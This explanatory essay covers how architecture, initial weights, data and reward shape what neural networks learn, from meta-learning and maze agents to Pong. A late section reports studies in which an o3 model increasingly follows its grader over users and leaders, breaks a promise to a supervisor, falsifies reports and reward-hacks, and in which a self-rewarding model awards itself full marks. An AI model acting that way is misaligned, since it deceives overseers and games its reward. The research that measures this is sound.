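Meta-learning replaces random initial weights with ones from which a network can quickly learn new tasks of a particular kind. For example, a network might have a single weight w and two tasks, with losses (w − 4)² and (w − 6)². With a learning rate of 0.25, one gradient step moves w halfway to the value that a task needs. If w starts at 0, the losses after one step are 4 and 9, but if it starts at 5, both are 0.25. A procedure that minimises the loss after the step would therefore set the initial weight to 5.

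Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used this approach to test whether different architectures can acquire the same inductive bias. They trained 430 models of four types: fully connected networks, CNNs, LSTMs and transformers. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Draw four related tasks, each with a few labelled examples.
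2. For each task, start from the shared initial weights θ and take one gradient step, θ′ = θ − α × gradient, where α contains learned step sizes.
3. Measure the loss of θ′ on other examples from the same task.
4. Adjust θ and α to reduce this loss, averaged over the tasks.

The researchers ran 10,000 rounds for each of 16 sizes of every architecture, then picked the best size and trained it until it stopped improving. In the final test, each network had one gradient step to learn a new task. For comparison, they gave the same networks random initial weights and up to 200 ordinary training steps.

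### Concepts, remainders and alphabets

In the first set of tasks, the networks had to learn a concept such as "red and striped" from labelled examples. There were 16 possible objects, which differed in colour, shape, size and pattern. The networks received them either as small images or as strings of four bits. These are the accuracies after five examples:

| Architecture and input | Random weights, 200 steps (%) | Learned weights, 1 step (%) |
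|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, images | 63.5 | 82.3 |
| CNN, images | 71.7 | 84.2 |
| LSTM, images | 71.5 | 84.9 |
| Transformer, images | 71.6 | 85.8 |
| Fully connected, bits | 67.1 | 82.9 |
| LSTM, bits | 73.4 | 85.6 |
| Transformer, bits | 70.2 | 85.6 |

With learned initial weights instead of random ones, the gap between the best and worst networks shrank from 9.9 points to 3.5, and with ten examples it shrank from 8.4 to 1.2. This is partly because all the networks improved, which left less room for differences. The worst network made 1.37 times as many errors as the best with random weights and 1.25 times as many with learned ones, so the change is smaller in relative terms. The researchers also chose the network sizes that worked best with learned weights, which may have put the random ones at a disadvantage. Still, one step from good initial weights helped far more than any choice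 among these architectures.

In the second set of tasks, the networks had to work out from slightly noisy examples the remainder when a number from 0 to 99 is divided by m. Bencomo and colleagues learned the initial weights on odd values of m up to 39 and then tested even values up to 40. The table gives the mean squared error with 20 examples, so lower is better.

| Architecture and input | Random weights, 10 steps, even m | Learned weights, odd m | Learned weights, even m |
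|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, images | 35.1 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| CNN, images | 35.4 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| LSTM, images | 12.6 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Transformer, images | 8.8 | 0.88 | 2.48 |
| Fully connected, bits | 31.3 | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| LSTM, bits | 5.3 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Transformer, bits | 8.4 | 1.22 | 2.10 |

Learned weights greatly reduced every error, but the architectures still differed in performance. LSTMs did best on the values of m used in meta-learning. Bencomo and colleagues suggest that architectures that do well with random weights also tend to gain more from meta-learning. The transformer is an exception, since it was among the better networks with random weights and the worst with learned ones.

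The even values of m lie between odd values that the networks had trained on. When Bencomo and colleagues learned the weights on m up to 20 and tested m from 21 to 40, every architecture failed, with a drop in performance they call "catastrophic". The learned weights had not given any network a general method for finding remainders.

The third test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each network had to tell 20 new characters apart after five examples of each, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

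| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps (%) | Weights learned from all 30 alphabets (%) | Weights learned from 12 ancient alphabets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| CNN | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

The transformer has no built-in convolution, but it nearly matches the CNN when the initial weights are learned from all 30 alphabets. With random weights, only the CNN looks suitable. The choice of alphabets matters more for the transformer. When the researchers used only ancient ones, it lost 34 points and the CNN lost 5. The number of alphabets doesn't explain the transformer's drop, because five European ones gave it the same 89.6% as all 30. A CNN's shared filters already treat a pen stroke the same way wherever it appears, while a transformer has to learn something similar from the practice tasks.

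Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is "only a weak constraint" on what these networks can do. That seems right for tasks close to those used in meta-learning, but the Omniglot results suggest that architecture matters more when the meta-learning tasks are less representative. Learned initial weights also depend on data, because they are set before the network sees examples of the new task but after training on a great many examples of related ones. The method learned step sizes as well, so the results can't be attributed to the initial weights alone.

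### Training a network to match an untrained one

A random CNN has had no practice tasks, so anything useful it can teach another network must come from its architecture or from the way its weights were drawn. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, developed a method called guidance to test this. They process the same batch of inputs with a target network and a guide network, and add a penalty for differences between their internal activity to the target's loss:

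loss = task loss + Σ over matched layers (1 − CKA)

Only the target's weights change. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange the inputs relative to one another, so the layers can have different numbers of units. CKA is 1 if the arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale.

Suppose the inputs are a red apple, a red chilli and a green apple, and each layer has only one unit. CKA is then the squared correlation between the two units' activations. A unit that responds to red gives 1, 1 and 0, and a unit that responds to roundness gives 1, 0 and 1. CKA is 0.25, which adds 0.75 to the loss.

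Subramaniam and colleagues chose target networks that usually do badly at a task and guide networks whose architecture suits it. The image results below are the percentage of ImageNet photographs whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

| Target and task | Guide | No guide (%) | Trained guide (%) | Untrained guide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 50 layers, images | ResNet-18 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 13.1 |
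| Fully connected, 3 wide layers, images | ResNet-18 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 39.5 |
| CNN without residual connections, images | ResNet-50 | 70.0 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
| Simple recurrent network, copying | Transformer | 14.4 | 23.3 | 42.6 |
| Transformer, parity | Recurrent network | 72.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |

The untrained ResNet-18 put the right label in its top five only 0.24% of the time, so its answers were of no use to another network. Yet it improved both fully connected networks, and helped the deeper one more than a trained ResNet-18 did. An untrained transformer also tripled the recurrent network's accuracy at copying. The sequences had at most 40 numbers from 1 to 10, which take about 133 bits to store, so the recurrent network had been failing on sequences far shorter than the longest that a state of its size could copy.

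Where a guide had to be trained to help, the benefit probably came from what it had learned. In language modelling, a trained transformer reduced the recurrent network's perplexity from 69.2 to 40.0, while an untrained one reduced it only to 59.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. The untrained ResNet-50 gave no clear benefit to the CNN without residual connections. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that the two networks already share most of their architectural bias, and that residual connections affect internal activity mainly after training. The gain on parity is small compared with the variation between runs, so it isn't strong evidence that a trained guide helps there.

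### What the untrained guide passes on

When the researchers removed the guide from the 50-layer network after 150 training steps, the network still avoided the overfitting that normally ruins it. MIT CSAIL's *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential* describes a later version of the test, in which a few steps of matching a guide on random noise, before any training on the real task, also had lasting benefits. The guide had apparently moved the target network to a better starting point. This agrees with Bencomo and colleagues' finding that initial weights can produce some of the effects that people usually attribute to architecture.

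MIT CSAIL reports that distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs, by contrast failed completely when the guide was untrained. The random network was useful only for how its layers arranged the inputs.

It is less clear that this useful part was specific to convolution. Guidance gives every matched layer its own training signal, which could help a 50-layer network regardless of the guide's design. Subramaniam and colleagues also gave the guide random noise while the target processed real photographs, and overfitting still disappeared. They take this as evidence that the guide transfers a bias rather than information about the images. But the guide's activity on unrelated noise contains no information about which photographs are alike, so the penalty may partly work by restraining the target's weights in general.

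The best evidence for something more specific comes from the networks' mistakes. The researchers guided one fully connected network with a ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer. They then measured how often two networks were right or wrong on the same images, corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The two guided networks agreed with each other about as much as their guides did. A general restraint would not obviously produce this pattern.

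Even so, the deeper fully connected network reached only 13.1% with its untrained guide, compared with 89.2% for a trained ResNet-18. *Training the Untrainable* therefore says that an untrained guide transfers "only part of the architectural prior". A fully connected layer can reproduce any convolution if its weights repeat in the right pattern and the rest are zero, but ordinary training seldom produces that pattern, and guidance evidently doesn't fully produce it either.

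### Do all capable models end up alike?

If training data were powerful enough, a network's starting point might hardly matter. Huh and colleagues made a similar claim in 2024 with the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even across different architectures and between image and text models. They attributed this to the models approaching a shared statistical description of reality.

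Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of the apparent convergence could come from the measurement. The raw CKA score of two unrelated networks is above zero and rises with the number of units, so larger models can look more alike by chance. For random activations in two layers of d units, measured on n inputs, the score is about d ÷ (n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for layers of 100 units and 0.5 for layers of 1,000.

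Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report only the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one network's inputs, so that its activity on one item was paired with the other network's activity on a different item. They recomputed the score over many shuffles, repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time, and counted only similarity beyond what this produced by chance. After the correction, global similarity no longer grew much with model size. Local similarity still did, in that larger models increasingly agreed about which items are each other's nearest neighbours, though not about how far apart those neighbours are.

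That correction is now also disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the maximum over layers alone can remove the growth in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, since models could agree because they share spurious correlations. For example, if every photograph of an apple on the internet showed a red one, many architectures might group apples with other red things, and their agreement would reflect what was in the photographs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) regards the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but says there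 is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

### Transformers and state-space models

Comparing language models with different ways of handling memory is a more direct test of architecture. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) examined transformers, Mamba models and Jamba2, a hybrid of the two. In the transformers, one direction of activity accounted for a disproportionate share of the variation between tokens, while the Mamba models spread the variation much more evenly. In Jamba2, activity became more concentrated after each attention layer and spread out again over the following Mamba layers, which strongly suggests that attention causes the concentration.

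This architectural difference had little effect on how well a decoder could read facts such as a person's occupation or a country's official language. Decoders restricted to the same number of dimensions did about equally well on both types of model, and removing the directions with the most variation hurt performance on both by similar amounts. The transformer's dominant direction evidently did not hold most of the factual information.

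The models also largely agreed on which tokens were nearest neighbours. A transformer called Pythia reached this agreement with Mamba after about 4% of its training, while its global measures settled at about 25%. Since the agreement developed during training, the data are a more likely source than anything the two designs share. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz caution that their measurements don't establish what affects the models' output, so this agreement in representation is not yet evidence of shared salience.

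Studies of individual features have found similar results. Researchers often look for these features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's activity into many components, with only a few active at a time. *Towards Universality* (2024) found many similar features in transformers and Mamba models. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, also found no systematic divergence, but reports that Mamba combined unrelated formatting oddities that Pythia kept separate.

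Architecture also affects linguistic features to some extent. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) found that transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks can organise linguistic information in similar ways, but models of the same family tend to resemble one another. Its results do not support the idea that scale alone makes all models converge.

### How models represent the last digit

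Researchers have varied data and architecture separately when studying how language models represent numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings that language models learn for the numbers 0 to 999. In every model they checked, the embeddings contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same patterns appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no network.

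A repeating pattern may not be useful if larger differences between numbers with the same last digit obscure it, so the researchers trained linear decoders to read remainders from the embeddings. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, and the remainder after division by 2 shows whether the number is even. On the scale below, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model trained on the same text | Remainder after dividing by 2 | Remainder after dividing by 10 |
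|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |

The LSTM had a stronger repeating pattern than the transformer, yet a linear decoder couldn't identify the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. Adding residual connections made this possible with the same text. The LSTM had fewer weights than the other models, but a 4-layer version did no better or worse than the 12-layer one, which suggests that size was not the main problem.

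Changing the data had just as large an effect. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each passage with numbers from other passages, the transformer's score for last digits fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. The training algorithm also mattered. The transformer scored 72 with AdamW, a common alternative to the algorithm used for the table.

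This feature depended on both the data and the architecture, because the text had to contain the information and the network had to be able to learn it in a usable form. The residual connections show that a fairly small change in design can decide whether the network is able to do so. The raw repeating patterns would have appeared under any of these designs, so a researcher who looked only at them would have found convergence and missed this difference.

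### Limits that no starting point removes

Initial weights and data can create or remove a default preference. The transformer learned to recognise new characters without built-in convolution, and changes to the training images made ordinary CNNs favour shape over texture. But both methods work by changing the weights, so neither can help where an architecture would fail with any weights.

This makes negative results harder to interpret than positive ones. A single success shows that the architecture permits the solution, but even many failures may be due to the training. The LSTM reached only 26% on Omniglot even with learned initial weights, but another LSTM of the same size might still do better. To establish a hard limit, researchers need an argument that covers all possible weights, such as the one that bounds how much text a fixed state can copy.

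Guidance could not help the greyscale fruit sorter either. If its guide received colour images, the penalty would push the sorter to treat a red apple and a green apple of equal brightness differently, but the sorter would still receive identical input for both.

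## What reward selects from the features already present

Before a network receives any reward, it already responds to some features more than others because of its architecture, initial weights and any earlier training. Reward changes these responses only through the network's behaviour. If two features lead to the same actions throughout training, the network earns the same reward whichever one it uses.

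### The policy-gradient update

In reinforcement learning, the network acts as a policy, which means that it gives each possible action a probability. A maze agent's actions are moves in four directions, and a language model's are next tokens. The system draws an action at random according to these probabilities, and a scoring procedure returns a reward. The simplest policy-gradient method then updates the weights:

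new weights = old weights + η × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log P(action | input)

The gradient gives the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more likely. The baseline is usually an average, such as the average reward over several attempts at the same task. An action becomes more likely in similar situations if its reward is above the baseline, and less likely if its reward is below it.

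The network has to produce an action before reward can strengthen it. Suppose a language model solves a problem in one of every 1,000 attempts, and each update compares a group of 16 attempts. Only 1.6% of groups will contain a correct answer. In the others, every attempt earns the same reward, so none differs from the average and the weights don't change. With a success rate of one in 100, 14.9% of groups contain a correct answer. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same reasoning to a model's motivations, since reward can evaluate only those the model tries out.

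The update also depends on what the network computes, because it changes a weight only if a small change in that weight would alter the probability of the action. A network that sees only in greyscale can't distinguish a red apple from a green one of the same brightness, so rewarding it for choosing the red one can't teach it to prefer red. If the architecture allows a feature, many updates can build it up in the earlier layers, even if the network didn't start with it. But features that already affect the output have an advantage, because reward can strengthen them from the first update.

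### Two features that always occur together

Imagine that the fruit sorter controls a robot arm, which earns a reward for picking up apples. It computes

score = a × redness + b × roundness

and the higher the score, the more likely it is to pick up the fruit. Redness and roundness are each either 1 or 0. Every apple in training has both, and nothing else has either, so each update changes a and b by the same amount. Training might have this effect:

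| | a | b | Score of red, round apple | Score of red chilli | Score of green apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After training | 2.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The chilli's lead of 0.2 over the green apple is unchanged because it came from the initial weights and no reward in training depended on it. A robot that started with 0.1 for colour and 0.3 for shape would be just as good at picking up the training apples but would prefer the green apple to the chilli. The input encoding can also determine which feature the robot favours, as in the earlier example where colour was encoded on a larger scale than shape.

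A milder version of the problem arises when a rewarded property and another trait merely tend to occur together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and growth ÷ average growth

Growth is the factor by which training multiplies the weight of an answer. Suppose a model has ten equally likely answers, of which five are correct. Four of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones are polite. If training doubles the weight of the correct answers, the share of polite answers rises from 5 in 10 to 9 in 15, or 60%, although nobody rewarded politeness. If every answer has a trait, or none does, the trait's share can't change in this way because its covariance with growth is zero.

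The study first tested this on a table of action probabilities, without a neural network. The reward function was the same every time, but traits became more common if they correlated with good actions and rarer if they correlated with bad ones. Traits can therefore spread without any architectural bias towards them.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Ties of this kind can cause goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in randomly generated mazes, then tested them in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably went to the gem, so they seemed to have learned to look for the colour, not the shape.

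Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that image size contributed to this result. The software shrank each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent received it. In the largest mazes, which were 25 squares wide, each square was then only two or three pixels across. The line disappeared completely about half the time, and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent can't choose a red line that is missing from its input, so the mazes where the line disappeared are not evidence that the agent prefers colour.

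They therefore built a simpler version with small mazes, pure colours and objects that were always visible. Each agent took about 40 minutes of computing to train instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000. To measure preferences, they recorded which object an agent reached first in each of 1,000 test mazes. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of the mazes counted as a full preference.

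The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, and all had learned to find the yellow line. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line while others chose the gem. Most agents remained competent in the new mazes.

### Colour channels and random seeds

The explanation has to do with how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, the objects look like this in each channel:

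| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (in training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

An agent that finds its goal through the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the red channel sees both the gem and the line, and the line looks exactly as it did in training. The agents differ in which channel they use, although the first may appear to care about colour and the second about shape.

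Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They generally did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, though the researchers had expected a stronger relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red one but also the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

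The encoding made the tie possible, because it presents yellow in two separate channels and the reward favours neither. Chance then determined which channel an agent learned to use. The seed controlled both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered more. The backgrounds probably had an effect too. The original textures were spread unevenly across the three channels, and the results for red and green lines became more alike when the researchers made the backgrounds black.

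Color channels don't fully explain which object an agent chooses. A pure red line on black appears in only one channel, so agents trained to reach it should all have learned to detect it through that channel. Yet when Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave 100 of these agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each, and the researchers could not explain why.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, so testing a handful would probably have missed it.

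### How earlier goals affect later ones

In another maze experiment, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then gave them pairs of other objects to choose from. Agents tended to favour an object that shared only the training goal's shape over one that shared only its colour. Brown and Young attribute this to the inductive bias of CNNs, but a general CNN bias can't be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the opposite preference using CNNs and the same training algorithm. The two studies used different colours, shapes and image sizes, any of which could have reversed the preference.

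Brown and Young mainly wanted to predict how an agent's preferences depend on its training history. They trained many of their agents on one goal and then on another, and modelled an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version of their model, each feature has a fixed learning strength s. Training on a goal raises the goal's value to a set level, and each of the goal's features contributes to the increase in proportion to s². If shape has a strength of 2 and colour a strength of 1, then for an agent trained on a red cross, 80% of the cross's value comes from its shape and 20% from its colour.

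The order of training also matters in this model. Suppose all features have equal strength, and training raises the value of each goal to 10:

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red ring only | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When the agent starts on the red ring, it already gives the ring's colour a value of 5. Colour and shape share the remaining 5 equally. After both stages, the agent still prefers a blue cross to a blue ring, although it earned reward from a ring more recently than from a cross.

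The trained agents showed the same effects. They kept valuing features of the first goal, and a feature that both goals shared became stronger and hindered learning of new ones. But a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Each combination of goals also had only one agent, so it is hard to separate the effect of a particular training history from that of the random seed.

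### Does reward add abilities to a pretrained model?

A language model has usually processed trillions of tokens before its first reward, so it can already produce far more kinds of behaviour than an untrained maze agent. Reinforcement learning often improves its scores on mathematics and programming. The improvement could come from new abilities or from more frequent use of abilities it already had.

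First-try accuracy can't show whether training gave a model a new ability or made it use an existing one more often. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 70%, its test score improves greatly, even though it could already find the solution. A fairer test is to give the original model many attempts and check whether it ever succeeds.

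*Neural Thickets* (2026) supports the view that much of the ability is already nearly in place after pretraining. It reports that weights suited to many different tasks lie densely around those of a pretrained model. Its proposed training method makes random changes to the weights, keeps the changes that do well on a task and combines the resulting models' answers. If random guessing can find a specialist near the pretrained weights, pretraining must have produced most of the specialist's ability.

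However, reweighting small steps can produce what looks very much like a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 98%, it will complete the proof in 36% of attempts. The model already got each step right most of the time before training, so reward added a new ability only if completing the whole proof counts as one.

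Reward can also strengthen tendencies broader than the behaviour it scores. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training for beneficial traits into a larger reinforcement-learning run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and did better on tests of deception, harmful advice and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended). It also improved in areas unrelated to the training, even when the trait data came from a single domain. A likely reason is that the reward strengthened general tendencies already available from pretraining. The broad effects of fine-tuning on harmful medical advice also suggest this.

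Chance can influence which tendencies become dominant, as it did in the mazes. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained 60 copies of a small Qwen model on the same prompts in the same order. Each copy rated its own answers from 0 to 9, and training used these ratings as rewards. The copies ended up with very different personas. Some claimed to have feelings, one identified as "the Guardian Angel of China", and another earned high ratings by declaring that its answer deserved full marks.

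Zhong describes this as a toy project, and it probably exaggerates the role of chance. Half the copies received a different rating question, but copies with the same question also varied. More importantly, the reward changed as each model changed. A copy that happened to rate a certain style highly would produce that style more often and rate it again. A fixed reward lacks this feedback, so it should allow less random variation.

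### Models that side with their grader

In language models, there can also be a tie between what the developers want and what the grader, the automated procedure that scores the model's answers, rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model earns the same reward whichever of the two it follows. Green apples can break the tie between colour and shape, but more examples won't necessarily break this one in the developers' favour, because the grader scores those too, and each update reinforces what it rewards even where the developers want something else.

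Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

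gap = logit(rate of double marks if the grader prefers them) − logit(rate of double marks if the users do)

where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. The documents had to include an opposing party because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. They described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behave, so the models couldn't simply imitate them.

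The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The original gpt-oss-120b had also favoured the grader, so the training may not have fully overcome this preference.

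They then examined four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, without safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its choices between the other parties changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents, which should have affected every comparison. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

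A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. This is how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
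|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

After fine-tuning on either set of documents, the early version broke its promise much less often, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two columns is therefore more informative than looking at either figure alone. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar increase in sensitivity to the grader.

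The network's architecture can't explain why the late version behaved differently from the early one, because both came from the same training run. Pretraining probably supplied the concept of a grader, since ordinary text contains plenty of exams, code tests and performance reviews. Reinforcement learning then made the grader's preferences more salient, which gave the concept more influence over what the model did.

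Training that rewards cheating can strengthen a model's shift towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack. When choosing between two ways of writing a list in code, it shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to only 15.

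In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Whether reinforcement learning makes a model seek reward thus seems to depend on the model or on the kind of reinforcement learning.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

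A habit that works in one training environment may be useless in another, but reward-seeking, or doing what the grader rewards, works in all of them. Suppose developers have enough compute for 1,000 rounds of training. Each round takes place in one environment and increases the weight of any strategy that works there by 1%. Each environment's successful habit starts with a weight of 1 and reward-seeking with only 0.0001, but every round strengthens reward-seeking.

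| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each habit | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,959 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The habit easily outweighs reward-seeking when there is one environment, but with 100, no habit gets enough practice, and reward-seeking overtakes them all despite its very low starting weight.

*Physics of RL* examines this idea with a more detailed mathematical model. It finds that more varied training can make up for reward-seeking being rare at the start, and that the amount of variety required follows a simple scaling law. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments like this one by measurement, since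 most discussion so far has been qualitative.

The argument depends on how quickly a model can learn the individual tasks. Programming skills carry over from one task to another, so real habits get more practice than those in the example. Reward-seeking may also start more slowly than the table suggests, because an ordinary policy gradient strengthens a strategy only when the model tries it. The model also needs a way to work out what the grader rewards. A language model can read a task's tests and instructions and draw on what it learned about grading in pretraining, but a maze agent's 64 × 64 pixels don't describe a grader.

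If the prediction is right, more varied training might explain why o3 showed the effect and Olmo 3 did not. Testing that would require comparing their training environments, but OpenAI has not published o3's.

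## Two architectural changes made to steer behaviour

When reward doesn't distinguish between two features, a designer can steer the network towards one of them, for example by removing the other from its input. Researchers have tried this with agents that play video games. A designer can also mark a distinction that should matter but hardly shows in the input. Some recent language models use such markings to distinguish instructions from the documents they process.

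### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so its paddle is nearly always level with it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation of 99.6% between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore play well by lining up with the opponent's paddle instead of watching the ball.

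Agents trained on the game's pixels beat the opponent by an average of 16.4 points. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents did about as badly as ones that moved at random. They had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, a case of goal misgeneralisation like the one in the mazes. The paddle may have been easier to detect than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

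Importance maps, a common way of checking such agents, had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision. They showed the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible, but not what the agent uses each object for.

### Objects, relations, actions

A concept bottleneck makes a network base its decisions on a list of properties that people can understand. Delfosse and colleagues built agents with two bottlenecks in a row:

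1. Objects. A detector turns the image into a list of objects, each with its type, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. Relations. Fixed formulas calculate relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. Actions. A small neural network learns from reward to choose actions using the relations. The researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read.

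Suppose the agent's paddle is 100 pixels from the top of the screen, the opponent's is at 70 and the ball is at 72. The agent's paddle is 30 pixels below the opponent's and 28 below the ball, so a rule based on either distance would move it up. If the ball then drops to 130 while the opponent stays at 70, a rule based on the distance to the opponent still moves the agent's paddle up, and the agent misses the ball.

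The decision tree for Pong showed that the agent relied on the distance between the paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then deleted the opponent from the list of objects, which also removed every relation involving it, and trained a new agent.

| Agent | Average lead in ordinary Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 16.4 | like random play |
| Objects and relations | 17.2 | like random play |
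| Objects and relations, opponent deleted | 17.5 | still plays well |
| Random moves | −20.7 | |

The bottleneck alone did not fix the failure, since the agent with the full list of objects failed in the same way as the pixel agent. It mainly made the mistake visible and easy to remove. Removing the opponent from the input set a hard limit on what the agent could use, as greyscale images did for the fruit sorter.

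Deleting only the distance between the paddles might not have been enough, because a neural network could have calculated it by subtracting one position from the other if both had stayed in the input. In the researchers' tests, removing all the relations made a clear difference to neural-network agents in only one of nine games, because the networks could recompute them.

### What the correction required

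The researchers gave the agents an almost perfect detector that reads objects from the game's memory, so the agents did not have to learn to find them. When the researchers simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural-network versions of the agents still learned comparable strategies in every game but one. Detecting objects in photographs or video is harder, and some of what matters in a scene isn't an object. The maze in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, doesn't fit into a list of objects.

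A person also had to recognise that the opponent's paddle was the wrong feature. In Pong this is easy to see from the decision tree, and deleting the feature does little harm because an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is. In other games the opponent's position might be essential, and deleting it could make the agent worse.

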